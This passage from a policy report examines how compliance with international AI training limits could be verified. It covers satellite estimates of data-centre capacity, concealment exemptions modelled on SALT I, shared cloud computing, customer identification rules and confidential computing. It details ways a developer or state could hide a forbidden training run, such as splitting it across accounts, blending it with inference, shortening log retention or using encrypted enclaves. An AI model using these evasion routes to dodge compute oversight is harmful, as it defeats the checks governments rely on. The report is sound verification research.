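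The second is to describe a replacement as maintenance. Each step can look modest even if the equipment ends up completely different, so it matters what each change is compared with. The EPA's 20 percent rule would have assessed each project separately. SALT II's 5 percent rule measured every change against the missiles each side had tested by May 1, 1979, so small changes could not add up to a large one. A fixed baseline like this is the better model, but it needs a reliable record of the original and has to cover the right features. A phased-array radar could replace an old one at the same site and for the same stated purpose, and still be far more useful for missile defense.

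The third is to extend an old contract. Governments often sign a general agreement first and settle the quantities, price and financing years later, which lets them present a new sale as part of the original agreement. The NSG's 2006 requirement for documents was a sensible response, but it let governments wait until someone challenged a sale before producing them. If the NSG had required China to give the other members a copy of its contract when it joined in 2004, they could have checked whether the contract covered two reactors or four.

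## Security at existing data centers and what it hides from outside

An operator can hide a data center's chips more easily than the electricity they use. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and at a large site much of the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. An observer who has never been inside can therefore estimate how much computing the site could do. Some ordinary security and building practices make that estimate much less accurate, while others barely affect it, so how much a usual-practice exemption would hinder verifiers depends on which practices it covers.

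### Estimating capacity from outside

The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look for a large building with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. Warehouses can be just as big but lack this combination.

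The analysts then count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat the site can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They use that figure to work out the power available to the computers and then the probable number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit for the site implied.

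The estimates are usually less accurate than that. Epoch AI warns that a site's true cooling capacity could in principle be double or half what the model predicts. Where the researchers had another figure to compare, their estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of it, but they had tuned the model on the same cases. They also found that 80 percent of estimates of computer power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a fairer guide. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure is then probably between 71 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

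Analysts can use power connections to check a data center's capacity from outside. At xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. Satellite images later showed another substation of about the same size, so an analyst could infer a further 150 MW. That estimate matched the utility's plans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

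Public records help too, especially air quality permits, which list the number and size of the backup generators. Company announcements are less reliable. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image taken that month showed unfinished foundations.

Other images help show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes a satellite picture of a Meta data center in which smears of color over the cooling fans show that the fans were turning. Infrared cameras pick up heat directly. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a site in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to distinguish active cooling units and transformers from idle ones. Customers can now order similar images of any place on Earth, according to UP42's *SatVu*.

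Satellites can detect the exhaust from a data center's power plant. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA instrument to measure pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a larger site in Memphis. They first detected a plume in December 2025 and saw emissions grow as the company added turbines.

None of these methods identifies the workload. The Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, and its chillers and transformers would give off heat the same way if the machines inside were training an AI model. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a data center either, because rental deals are secret. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating the number of operations from a site's energy use, but they expect this to catch only large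 violations.

Small sites are also hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed every smaller one. At 1 MW, a data center's cooling units look like those on hospitals and supermarkets. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Some of the rest is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, not because it is secret.

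### Ordinary practices and what they hide

Almost all large data halls have few or no windows, which keeps out sunlight, dust and burglars. This hides the racks of computers from someone on the ground but makes little difference to satellite images, which mostly show the roof. Before the roof goes on, an image of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder plans to install, so regular images during construction can reveal some of what the finished building hides.

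**Covered equipment yards.** A roof over the cooling units prevents analysts from counting fans, and a building around a substation hides its transformers. Operators have ordinary reasons for both, including noise and, in the Gulf, heat. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors anyway, but their cooling towers are outside. According to Epoch AI, substations are often covered in China and usually open in the United States. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. Epoch AI's researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

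**Fences and airspace.** Practically every large site has a fence. It stops people from walking up to count generators but hides nothing from above, and seeing it can help analysts identify the facility. Aircraft and drones can see more than satellites because they fly lower and can look from the side. In 2025, aerial photographs of the first Colossus site showed 35 gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15. Governments restrict flights over some sites for safety or security, but it is unclear how many data centers are protected this way. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage, so at least some are not. Flight restrictions make little difference to a foreign verifier, since a state can refuse foreign aircraft anyway.

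**Unlisted addresses.** Some operators keep addresses private to protect a site from attack or to avoid alerting competitors, while others, such as Google, publish a list of locations. No complete public directory exists. An unlisted site is harder to find, but someone who knows roughly where to look can still find it. Epoch AI knew only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, and found them by looking for buildings like one it had already identified in Indiana.

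Developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) while they compare sites, so that competing towns don't learn which properties they are considering. Saxena (2026) reports in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that developers also want to protect engineering designs and the names of possible tenants. The head of Applied Digital, a developer with a project in Louisiana, said in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) that plans for a new site can affect a listed company's share price, and that an NDA protects officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules.

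Non-disclosure agreements between local governments and data center companies often cover a project's size and its demand for energy and water, according to Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. An outside analyst would use these figures to check an estimate made from images. A survey described in the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* found at least one such agreement in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers.

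The use of NDAs with local governments is also changing quickly. Microsoft gave them up in March 2026, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November. These promises don't always bind partners and contractors, Saxena notes, and Microsoft still protects its trade secrets and data center designs, according to GeekWire. Companies can also keep information out of public documents in other ways. In Georgia, a Google agreement with a local water authority had page after page blacked out, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026).

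The SALT I concealment ban protects monitoring by "national technical means," such as satellites and radar, so it would not normally cover an NDA that keeps a town's water records secret. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any way a government can check compliance without the other government's approval, including encouraging whistleblowers and analyzing customs records. If a treaty adopted that meaning, an ordinary confidentiality contract could count as a concealment measure.

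**Electromagnetic shielding.** Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal something about the data they process. Metal linings in the walls block these signals, which impedes eavesdroppers with sensitive receivers, usually close to the building. The linings can also protect the equipment from interference. Military and intelligence agencies have used shielding for decades in rooms where they handle secrets. It seems to be unusual for whole commercial data centers, but operators have little reason to advertise it.

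**Isolated networks.** An operator can cut a network off from the internet to prevent remote break-ins. This also impedes cyber espionage, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists among the ways intelligence agencies could look for violations. Isolation is standard for classified work, and the large cloud companies sell isolated systems to governments. It is less common in commercial data centers, which need connections to serve their customers.

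**Classified government sites** combine most of the practices above with secrecy laws that forbid employees to talk about their work. The buildings are often easy to see, and the US National Security Agency's large data center in Bluffdale, Utah, appears on ordinary satellite maps. But secrecy blocks access to the permits, staff and interior, which a verifier would need in order to learn what the computers do. The number of such sites is also partly secret, although commercial companies own most of the world's AI chips.

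### Three buildings under the SALT I test

In the following invented cases, an AI agreement copies the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment and its exemption for current practices. The exemption covers only practices already in use on the day the agreement is signed.

A windowless hall that an operator built two years before signature is clearly allowed. Its walls keep out dust and thieves and hide almost nothing from a satellite, and building halls this way was a current construction practice. Because the exemption protects practices, the operator could also build another hundred windowless halls after signature.

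A second operator has its cooling units in an open yard when the agreement is signed. A year later it puts a roof over them, with gaps at the sides for air, and explains that the neighbors had complained about the noise. The roof impedes verification because analysts can no longer count the fans. An infrared image might still show heat leaving the building, but that is a poor substitute for counting, since a half-idle site can give off as much heat as a smaller one at full power.

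The exemption should not protect this roof, because the site kept its cooling equipment in an open yard when the agreement was signed. But the government could reply that other operators in the country already kept theirs indoors, and the 1972 text doesn't specify whose practice counts. This mattered less for the Soviet Union, which owned all its shipyards, but a country with dozens of private operators could claim that the most secretive company's practice covers all of them. Even without that argument, the roof would still be legal if it was really built because of the noise complaints, since it would then not be deliberate concealment. A foreign government would have trouble checking the real reason.

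In the third case, a company learns after signature that spies are trying to steal its models, and installs shielding at all its data centers. The threat is well documented, but the shielding is new, so the exemption for current practices does not cover it. Shielding installed during an overhaul would be exempt only if the company's overhauls already included shielding at signature. The exemption therefore gives the least protection to the measure with the best security justification.

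The shielding is also deliberate concealment in the ordinary sense, since its purpose is to stop outsiders from picking up signals. If the suspected spies work for the treaty partner, the company is hiding the signals from the same government that wants to verify compliance. SALT II's definition would help the company, because it covers only measures meant to hinder verification, and the shielding is meant to prevent theft. Under SALT I, which lacks that definition, the company's best defense is that the shielding does not impede verification by national technical means (NTM). That may well be true, because a receiver far outside the country would probably pick up very little even from an unshielded building. To prove otherwise, the accuser would have to reveal what it had intercepted.

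### When protection also conceals

Knowing why an operator installed the roof or the shielding does not help the verifier. A roof blocks the same view whether the operator wanted to reduce noise, hide the fans or both. If a noise complaint is enough to justify a roof, a government that wants to hide its capacity can wait for a complaint and then build one.

Pollution controls can hide a power plant's activity even when that isn't their purpose. Gauld and colleagues found that the Colossus 2 turbines emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026. The permit for the site's 41 permanent turbines requires equipment that would cut this to about 47 kilograms an hour, which the researchers calculated is too low for their method to detect. By following the permit, the company would therefore remove one of the signs that its power plant is running. An agreement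 has to allow such equipment, because making verification easier doesn't justify dirtier air, even though the verifier loses as much information as if the company had installed it to hide the plant.

The larger Minuteman shelters, which came into use when the silos were hardened, raised the same problem, and the dispute over them eased only after the two governments agreed on a rule that applied regardless of a shelter's purpose. A data center would be harder to deal with in one respect, because a roof over a cooling yard can stay up as long as the building does, whereas each silo shelter came down within weeks.

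### Keeping the walls or replacing the evidence

Operators have good reasons to want an agreement to leave their existing security in place. In 1972 very few governments had satellites that could photograph a silo, so uncovering one exposed it mainly to the treaty partner. Today anyone can buy detailed satellite images, often for less than a few hundred dollars per square kilometer. An operator that uncovered its equipment yard for a foreign verifier would also expose it to competitors, thieves and saboteurs.

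Strong security can also help an agreement work, because someone who steals a powerful model can run it in a place no verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep models inside a data center, which the verifier would then monitor closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless verification could expose sensitive information. An operator could reasonably object to a treaty that made its models easier to steal.

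This argument is stronger for some practices than for others. Companies defended NDAs with local officials as necessary, then several of the largest gave them up within a year. Microsoft's *Putting communities first* calls these NDAs "common industry practice" while announcing that the company will end them. In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, officials negotiated a $10 billion data center without NDAs and published the contract and the terms for water and power. A practice can therefore be usual without being necessary, and an exemption based on what was usual at signature would protect unnecessary practices as well as necessary ones.

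Verifiers have little reason to object to walls, since seeing through them would not reveal the workloads inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other evidence, such as power meters, devices that monitor traffic between chips, staff interviews and whistleblower protection. A verifier could accept the roof over the cooling yard in return for readings from a meter on the site's power supply. The readings would be more accurate than a count of fans, provided both sides trusted the meter, and nobody would have to prove why the operator built the roof. Similarly, sensors inside a shielded hall could make up for signals that the shielding blocks.

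Much of this technology still needs development, though interviews and whistleblower programs could start with relatively little preparation. According to Scher and Thiergart, physical inspections could also begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the site. Classified data centers are the hardest case because their owners would resist this kind of access.

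Another weakness of substitute evidence is that a verifier can't put a meter in a data center it doesn't know about. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting one under the sea or underground. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings, but chips made before tracking began could still be missing from the records. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that the number missing could be on the order of a million.

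To find those chips, verifiers would still depend partly on what they can see from outside. A roof over the cooling yard of a declared and metered site does little direct harm. But if most operators built such roofs, analysts would lose one of the main features they use to tell a data center from a warehouse, and an undeclared site would be easier to miss.

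## Shared cloud computing as a usual practice

A power meter at a declared data center shows how much electricity the site uses, but not who is using the computers or what for. AI developers often rent chips in a multi-tenant cloud, a data center where many customers share the machines and software keeps each customer's work separate. Sharing makes commercial sense because the chips are expensive and few customers need the same number all year. But a forbidden training run could take place alongside thousands of permitted jobs, with no outward sign to distinguish it from them.

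### How a provider rents out chips

A company that wants 1,000 H100s for a month first opens an account with a cloud provider, giving a name, a billing address and a way to pay. The provider also records when the company connects and from which IP addresses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, points out that customers can falsify much of this information.

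The company then reserves its chips. Providers also rent machines on demand and bill by the second or the hour, but 1,000 free chips close together are hard to find at short notice. Because the company reserves ahead, the provider usually knows how large the job is before it begins.

Scheduling software assigns the company particular machines, typically with eight AI chips each. It picks machines with fast links to one another, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. When the month ends, the software gives the same machines to other customers.

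While the job runs, the provider isolates it from other customers' jobs. Small customers may share a single machine that software divides into several virtual ones. A company training a large model usually takes whole machines, so it shares the building, the power supply and part of the network, but not the chips. Providers normally do not look at a customer's code or data, but they measure power use and the traffic between machines, and some also record how heavily each chip is used.

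The provider bills the company for the chips it uses and the hours it uses them, and sometimes for the data it moves in and out. The company can hardly falsify these figures, because the provider produces them. The provider keeps its logs for as long as its business or the law requires.

| Step | What the provider knows | What the host government can find out | What a foreign verifier can find out |
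|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, payment details and internet addresses, some perhaps false | The same, if its law lets it demand them, plus company and tax registers | Whatever the two companies have announced |
| Reservation | Number and type of chips, and the dates | The contract, on demand | Only very large deals that reach the news |
| Scheduling | Which machines did the job and how they were linked | The same, if the provider kept a record | Nothing without access |
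| Isolation | Power use and traffic, but not code or data | Possibly the code, by ordering the customer to produce it | Nothing without access or espionage |
| Billing | Chip-hours and often data traffic | The same, for example in a tax audit | At most the provider's total revenue |
| Logs | Past use, until the provider deletes the records | The same, and it can order the provider to keep them | Whatever the host government agrees to share |

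### What sharing hides and what a party can add

Some of this opacity comes from sharing itself and would exist even if everyone involved were honest. The site's electricity meter measures all the jobs together, so an outside reading can't be attributed to a single customer. Machines also move between customers, so an inspector who learns what a rack is doing on Monday may not know what it is doing on Thursday. A provider that doesn't read its customers' code cannot tell anyone what the code does.

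A government or company can also make a shared cloud more opaque than it needs to be. A provider could keep its logs for a week instead of a year, or rent machines to a reseller abroad without learning who the reseller's customers are. A developer could split one training run across ten accounts, much as criminals split bank deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. An operator could also run training and a chatbot on the same machines, so that the combined power use and traffic resemble neither workload.

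Most of these practices can have ordinary commercial reasons. An operator might discard logs to save on storage, use resellers to reach customers that a large provider would not pursue, or train models at night to make fuller use of its chips. As with the Minuteman shelters, a foreign government would have trouble proving that the motive was concealment.

A change is easier to prove than a motive, provided the parties recorded a baseline. If the baseline shows that a provider kept its logs for a year when the agreement was signed, a cut to one week is a new practice, whatever the reason. Resale is harder to assess this way. A provider that resold 1 percent of its capacity at signing and resells 40 percent five years later could argue that its practice has not changed.

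### A training run in a building of 50,000 chips

The limit on training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is 10^24 FLOP. That draft puts the H100's 16-bit peak at 989 trillion operations a second. For the share of the peak that training achieves, Heim and colleagues assume 34 percent in one example and the draft assumes 50 percent, so 40 percent, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, is a fair middle figure. The time that 1,000 chips need to reach the limit is then

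$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

At 34 percent of the peak the run takes 34 days, and at 50 percent it takes 23. With 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast, it could take as little as 12 days.

At a site with 50,000 H100s, this training run occupies 2 percent of the chips. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws 70 megawatts (MW) at full load, of which the training run uses 1.4 MW. An estimate of the site's power from satellite images could easily be wrong by 20 MW.

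Even an exact meter would not reveal the run. Operators rarely publish how much demand varies at a single site, so suppose that the load falls by 10 percent every night. That is 7 MW, five times the power of the training run. A verifier could remove the daily swing by averaging the readings over a month, but the 1.4 MW increase would look much the same if it came from a new customer answering users' requests. If the 1,000 chips had been busy with other work before the run, power use might barely increase.

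A larger run would be much harder to disguise. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at the same speed, a developer would need about 32,000 chips, almost two-thirds of the site. Heim and colleagues estimate about 60,000. The provider would have to turn away most of its other customers. How much sharing interferes with verification therefore depends heavily on an agreement's compute threshold.

Better records would help, but they would have to be nearly complete. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation. The run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. The site has 438 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of them to rule out such a run. Ordinary gaps in the records could easily be larger than that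 run. The verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are for uses of thousands of chips over several months, so this run is too small for them.

### Applying the exemption

The 1972 exemption, copied word for word, would not cover cloud rental, because renting out a machine is not construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. But providers might not need it. They share machines to save money, so sharing is not deliberate concealment, and the software that separates customers does not block a satellite's view. Sharing becomes a problem if an agreement also bans unintended concealment or protects monitoring methods other than satellites. The 2025 draft, for example, includes cyber and signals collection in its definition of national technical means, and the isolation that protects customers from one another also impedes a foreign intelligence agency.

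Suppose an agreement has such a wide ban but exempts current operating practices. If multi-tenancy counts as one, providers don't have to change anything and can run every new data center the same way. A government could then carry out the 1,000-chip run in any of these data centers, and nobody outside could check whether it was respecting the 10^24 FLOP limit.

If multi-tenancy is not exempt, providers might have to give customers separate, individually metered machines or open their logs to foreign inspectors. They would have to renegotiate existing contracts and leave idle some chips that other customers could have used. Most of the customers who paid for these changes would never have trained a large model.

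Of the several positions in between, the least burdensome is to exempt sharing but not any reduction in record-keeping after the agreement is signed. In the example, the provider would still have a bill for 1,000 chips and 29 days when an inspector asked for it. But this rule would favor providers that kept few records to begin with, so requiring every provider to keep records for a minimum period would work better than holding each to its existing practice.

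An agreement could instead exempt only small customers. A customer with 100 H100s would need 289 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the parties might exempt customers below that size and require more information about larger ones. To stay under the limit, the developer in the example would need at least ten accounts, and the heavy traffic between them could reveal that one developer controlled them all. This seems the best compromise for ordinary business, since most customers would notice no difference. A trustworthy party would still have to monitor the traffic, and the agreement would have to state the limit in H100-equivalents.

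The 2025 draft allows sharing but not the secrecy that normally comes with it. It would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Its commentary suggests that owners of small clusters could move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, so the draft might increase sharing. But inspectors would have continuous access, and if they could not get enough assurance about how the chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, whereas the 1972 wording did not assign it. The draft would protect the threshold much better, but a provider that had done nothing wrong could lose its business because the available monitoring methods were inadequate.

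### Identifying customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing should have to find out who their customers are, as banks do. A provider would ask what the customer wanted the chips for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet them to. It would also watch for usage that suggested training, and share information with other providers to catch customers who split their work between them.

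The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). The AGORA database of AI policies includes the text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* and lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would have to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed an account or last used it. A separate provision on reporting large training runs was based on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

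Even if the rule took effect, it would do little to help a foreign verifier. It does not apply to accounts whose owners are all American, so China would learn nothing about the American developers whose training it would most want to check. Providers would also have to protect the records from outsiders, except where the law allowed sharing.

Providers also wanted to limit their own duties. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition asked the department to let providers rely on what customers certified about their AI models. That would cost little and spare providers from looking into their customers' work. But a developer willing to break a limit on training would presumably also be willing to sign a false certificate.

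The United States has gone further in its export controls, which were written for goods that cross a border. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud access to controlled chips. The department did not consider cloud computing an export at the time, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argued that the Senate's version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

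In November 2026 the department restricted some cloud services by attaching conditions to the chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that an overseas data center will use them to supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers must also investigate who owns their customers.

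The rule applies above 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By the conversion in the 2025 draft agreement, that threshold equals about 758 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the chips among several buildings. The rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries rather than to limit training, but it shows that a government is prepared to regulate cloud rentals on roughly the scale of the 1,000-chip example.

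It is also much less generous to established practices than the SALT I exemption. A data center that was already supplying these customers has 90 days to obtain a license to continue, or it may face export restrictions. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve such customers from the rest. An AI treaty without an exemption for multi-tenancy could require this separation on a much larger scale.

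The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. To apply this exemption, the operator has to know something about the workload, which a cloud provider normally can't inspect. A customer could describe a forbidden job as work on a recommender system, and the operator couldn't check this from the customer's name and address.

### Reports from providers

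Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would protect their data centers, keep records, check what customers tell them and, if necessary, cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already use private companies this way. For example, airlines verify passengers' identities, and banks keep records that help the authorities trace illegal payments.

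A provider can use mainly its billing records to estimate the most computing a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues recommend reporting the speed available to the customer as well as the total. Suppose the developer in the example does a third of its training with each of three providers, one after another. No provider sees a job above 10^24 FLOP, but each can see that the customer has enough chips to reach that total in a month.

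Reporting would probably be a small burden, because only a few customers rent so many chips at once. The proposal is weaker in a treaty, because the provider may not be independent. It works best when a government wants to catch a company that is breaking its rules and the provider has good reason to help. But a government that had secretly ordered a training run could also order the provider to leave it out of the report. Several leading developers also own their data centers or have close ties to a provider, so some reports would come from the companies that the verifier wanted to check.

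Foreign verifiers should therefore treat a provider's report as a claim that needs checking, though it could still be useful. If a provider reported that 1,000 chips were used throughout March to answer users' requests, inspectors could compare this with network readings, and an employee who knew the report was false could contradict it. Without a report, the same employee would first have to identify which of thousands of jobs were suspicious.

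### Classifying workloads

Providers could also try to work out what kind of job each customer is running. A large training run uses thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. Its machines exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside. A chatbot constantly receives requests and sends answers, and its load varies with the time of day. Software can learn to recognize such differences without reading the customer's code.

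In one test that Heim and colleagues describe, such software was trained on more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips and distinguished between ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. The result is encouraging, but conditions were easier than in a commercial cloud because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few types of equipment, and nobody was trying to fool the software.

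Even a 5 percent error rate could be a problem. If a provider classified 10,000 jobs a month, it might get 500 wrong, and it could hardly justify wrongly reporting 500 customers to a foreign government. If it classified only the 100 largest jobs, it would make about five errors and could ask those customers for an explanation. So classification is more useful after a provider has sorted its customers by size.

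Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with. A developer could vary the pace of its training or mix it with other work, though this would probably slow it down. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would identify the workload if a state was trying to hide it, but think temporary access to the code could make classification more feasible. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and learns from the results, also makes training harder to identify, because producing those answers looks much like serving users. On-site inspectors would face similar problems. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

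### Separating AI from other computing

Under Article V of the 2025 draft, the parties would "aim to avoid" keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computer hardware, apart from equipment that supports the chips. The commentary compares this to START I, which forbade keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, where one kind of rocket could be mistaken for another. If a building contained only AI chips and their supporting equipment, inspectors would have fewer machines to examine and less unrelated activity to rule out.

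The commentary acknowledges that AI chips often share data centers with other hardware, that separating them from it is not strictly necessary, and that the inconvenience might outweigh the benefit. Customers may have good reason to keep their databases and ordinary software close to the AI chips that use them, since moving either would cost money and could slow their services.

The separation would also not cover the hardest case, in which the forbidden run takes place among chips that are answering users' requests. All 50,000 chips in the worked example are AI chips, so the site could host such a run while complying fully with Article V. To make that run easier to detect, an operator would have to separate training from other uses of AI, even though both use the same hardware.

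Scher and Thiergart consider one way of doing this especially promising. An operator could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. The 1,000-chip run would need eight such groups, which could not train a model together efficiently, and a single group would take 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to check the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but they would not need to see any customer's code.

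This method would give operators less flexibility. They could no longer use the same chips for a chatbot during the day and a large training run at night, and they would have to predict how many chips each business needed. They could keep fast links in some halls for permitted training, under closer monitoring, and limit the links only in the others. The method may also become less effective, because researchers are finding ways to train models on chips that communicate less often. The parties would then have to make the links slower or the groups smaller, until the restrictions began to interfere with ordinary services.

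## Customer confidentiality and limited inspection

Inspectors often need the customer's information to find out what a rented group of chips was doing. The provider has usually promised to keep that information secret, and the law may also require it. An exemption for usual practices could leave all of this secrecy in place. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material instead let inspectors in but limit what they can see and take away.

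### What binds a provider to silence

A cloud contract normally forbids the provider from looking at or disclosing a customer's data, except to run the service or comply with the law. A foreign inspector's request doesn't release the provider from the contract because it isn't law in the provider's country, but a domestic statute that implements a treaty could.

Trade-secret law gives customers a reason to insist on secrecy. In the United States, the European Union and China, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A developer that let inspectors copy its training code without a secrecy agreement could lose trade-secret protection for the code.

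Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a cloud provider may handle personal data only on its customer's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. European courts can enforce a foreign authority's order for such data only if it is based on an international agreement. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to guard non-personal data, which could include an AI model, against unlawful access by foreign governments.

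Health and banking have stricter rules. An American hospital's cloud provider must sign a contract limiting what it does with patient records, even if the records are encrypted and the provider has no key. EU banks must ensure their contracts for important cloud services let both the bank and its regulators inspect the provider. Banking secrecy is evidently compatible with inspection if the inspectors are also bound by secrecy.

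China's Data Security Law bars organizations from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. It is unclear whether this covers treaty inspectors, but a cautious company would ask first. China's revised state secrets law, in force since 2024, also protects "work secrets", meaning sensitive official information that falls short of a state secret. The United States has restricted transfers of bulk personal data to China since April 2025, though its rules exempt transfers that federal law or an international agreement requires.

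Most of these rules allow disclosure under another law, an international agreement or official permission. A provider may have to stay silent, but its government can usually choose to let it disclose.

### Confidential computing

Operators routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. Whoever controls the machine could then read it. Confidential computing closes this gap by keeping the data in a protected part of the hardware that even the provider can't read. It works roughly as follows:

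1. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint with a private key built into the hardware.
3. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against that of the approved software.
4. If both match, the customer releases the key that decrypts the data inside the protected area.

The provider still has its billing, power and traffic records. But if its government orders it to look at the customer's code, it can truthfully reply that it cannot. The government would have to go to the customer.

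A signed report can show a verifier who trusts the manufacturer that a genuine chip loaded particular software with its protections switched on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes more detailed reports, in which chips certify that a model came from specific code and data. It also notes that developers have already released a limited version of these certificates.

An ordinary report doesn't identify the workload if the approved software accepts any training code as input. It also doesn't cover other chips or the same chip's earlier jobs, so a developer could show the verifier only the reports from its permitted jobs. To prevent this, the same study suggests permanently restricting chips to system software that always issues a certificate.

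The hardware may not be secure enough for any of this. The study cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. China might also reject a report signed with a key that an American company installed, and the United States might reject one from a Huawei chip. For now, a signed report is useful supporting evidence, but a verifier shouldn't rely on it alone.

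### "The customer concealed it, not the state"

Suppose a company secretly carries out a forbidden training run on rented chips, using confidential computing so that the provider can't see it. When another government complains, the host government replies that the customer, not the state, concealed the run.

This is a good defense against the 1972 concealment ban, which binds only governments. International law does not usually treat a private company's conduct as the state's. The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the main exceptions in 2001. A state is responsible if it instructed, directed or controlled the company's conduct, or later adopted that conduct as its own. A foreign verifier would rarely have proof of secret instructions.

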